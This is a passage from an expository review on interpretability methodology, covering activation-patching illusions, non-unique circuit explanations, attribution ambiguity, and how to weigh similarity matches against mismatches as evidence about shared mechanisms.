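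Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this happens in a real language model and described it as activating a dormant pathway. According to figures quoted in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), exchanging one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, whereas exchanging all the activations at that point increased it by 8%. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the conclusion and argues that such effects can still be meaningful.

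Exchanging the whole layer as well is an easy way to spot the problem, but the comparison isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov's team considered valid also had a larger effect than exchanging the whole layer. A large gap between the two effects is a reason to distrust a result and test it in other ways.

Some exchange tests also involve searching for a way to read a concept out of the activations, and a flexible enough search will always succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can make any algorithm match any network perfectly. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. Restricting the search to linear maps helps, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a trained large language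 model storing such a concept nonlinearly. But *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps also pick up spurious pathways, including one through which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Researchers who compare concept scores can avoid most of this by fixing the concept vectors before the test, which prevents them from adjusting a vector to get the result they expected from the exchange. However, a badly chosen vector can still activate a dormant pathway.

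### More than one valid explanation

Several different explanations may pass every intervention test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks for which the candidate explanations could be listed. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. The strict causal tests that researchers use did not distinguish between them.

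*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same in large networks. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some with little overlap must have almost the same total effect on the output. If the network's top answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small difference between these circuits doesn't change the prediction. The paper proves that several such circuits exist for one task, but it doesn't show how often researchers will find them.

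Yavuz's results suggest that different groups of neurons can often produce the same effect. He took questions that require two steps, such as one whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate answer is "Simba", selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In 28 cases, inserting values from the intermediate question into all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of those cases, two groups of these neurons with no neuron in common could each do this alone. This happened mostly when the model initially had only a weak preference for the right answer, a pattern that Yavuz noticed after seeing some of the data.

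*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. When a method uses only inputs and outputs, different explanations fit the same data (underspecification). If it also examines the inside of a network, several mechanisms there may each be enough to produce the behaviour (overdetermination).

This ambiguity is less of a problem for comparing inputs when the scores come from a fixed formula. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that searching for a separate explanation of each input can produce different explanations even when the network did the same thing. A fixed formula such as gradient times activation, applied with fixed concepts, involves no search and always gives the same scores for the same input. The ambiguity then lies in the choice of formula and concepts, but that choice is the same for both inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)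 argues that every method involves such choices and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, because equally good models can rely on different features. This matters if researchers retrain a network between two comparisons, but it doesn't prevent them from comparing how one fixed network treats two inputs.

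### Are mismatches better evidence than matches?

There is a logical reason to trust mismatches more than matches. If a method is deterministic and computes its scores only from a given layer onwards, inputs with identical activations in that layer must have identical scores, so any difference in scores proves that the activations differ. A match proves much less, because many different activations lead to the same scores. One real difference is also enough to refute the claim that a network did the same thing with two inputs, whereas matches cannot establish it, because no number of them can cover every layer and every intervention. A mismatch was informative in the planted-cue control, where the outputs were similar despite a known change of evidence.

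The weakness of this argument is that activations nearly always differ, and the proof does not show that the difference matters. In the larger-of-two example, a difference of 0.1 in each activation reduced the cosine similarity from 1 to 0. Distances can also change with the method used to find the evidence, as they did in the driving study. Safaei and colleagues describe their maps as an approximation to the effect of an intervention, not as proof of a causal model.

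Whether passing or failing a similarity threshold is more informative depends on how often each kind of error occurs. Suppose that 95% of pairs that a network treats alike pass the threshold, but so do 60% of pairs that it treats differently. A pass then multiplies the odds that a pair was treated alike by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A failure multiplies the odds that it was treated differently by 0.40/0.05, or 8, so failures are much better evidence. If the scores are noisier and the threshold is stricter, the two rates might instead be 60% and 5%. A pass would then multiply the odds by 12, and a failure by only about 2.4.

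The second situation can arise in practice. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained language models to make choices for fictitious characters, then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each consideration. All the models chose well, but only some gave accurate reports. The team scored how much each part of a small added component contributed to the choices and to the reports. Among 32 pairs of models, the average cosine similarity between the two score vectors was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others.

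They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour came back. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share, so their higher similarity reflected a shared mechanism. Similarity still varied widely among the accurate models (standard deviation 0.26). Atkinson and colleagues therefore regard high similarity as sufficient evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but low similarity as only weak evidence that they are not.

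Their vectors also had very many entries, which makes a high similarity unlikely by chance. Two vectors of 19 broad concepts, most of which contribute to nearly every picture, can match far more easily. A researcher can estimate the error rates for a particular set of concepts by using pairs of inputs whose treatment is known, such as repeated versions of one input and inputs with a planted cue.

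Rai and colleagues use similarity without needing to know these rates in advance. They group inputs by their scores, without looking at the type of question, and treat the groups only as hypotheses about different mechanisms. They then find a circuit for each group and test whether it also works on the other groups.
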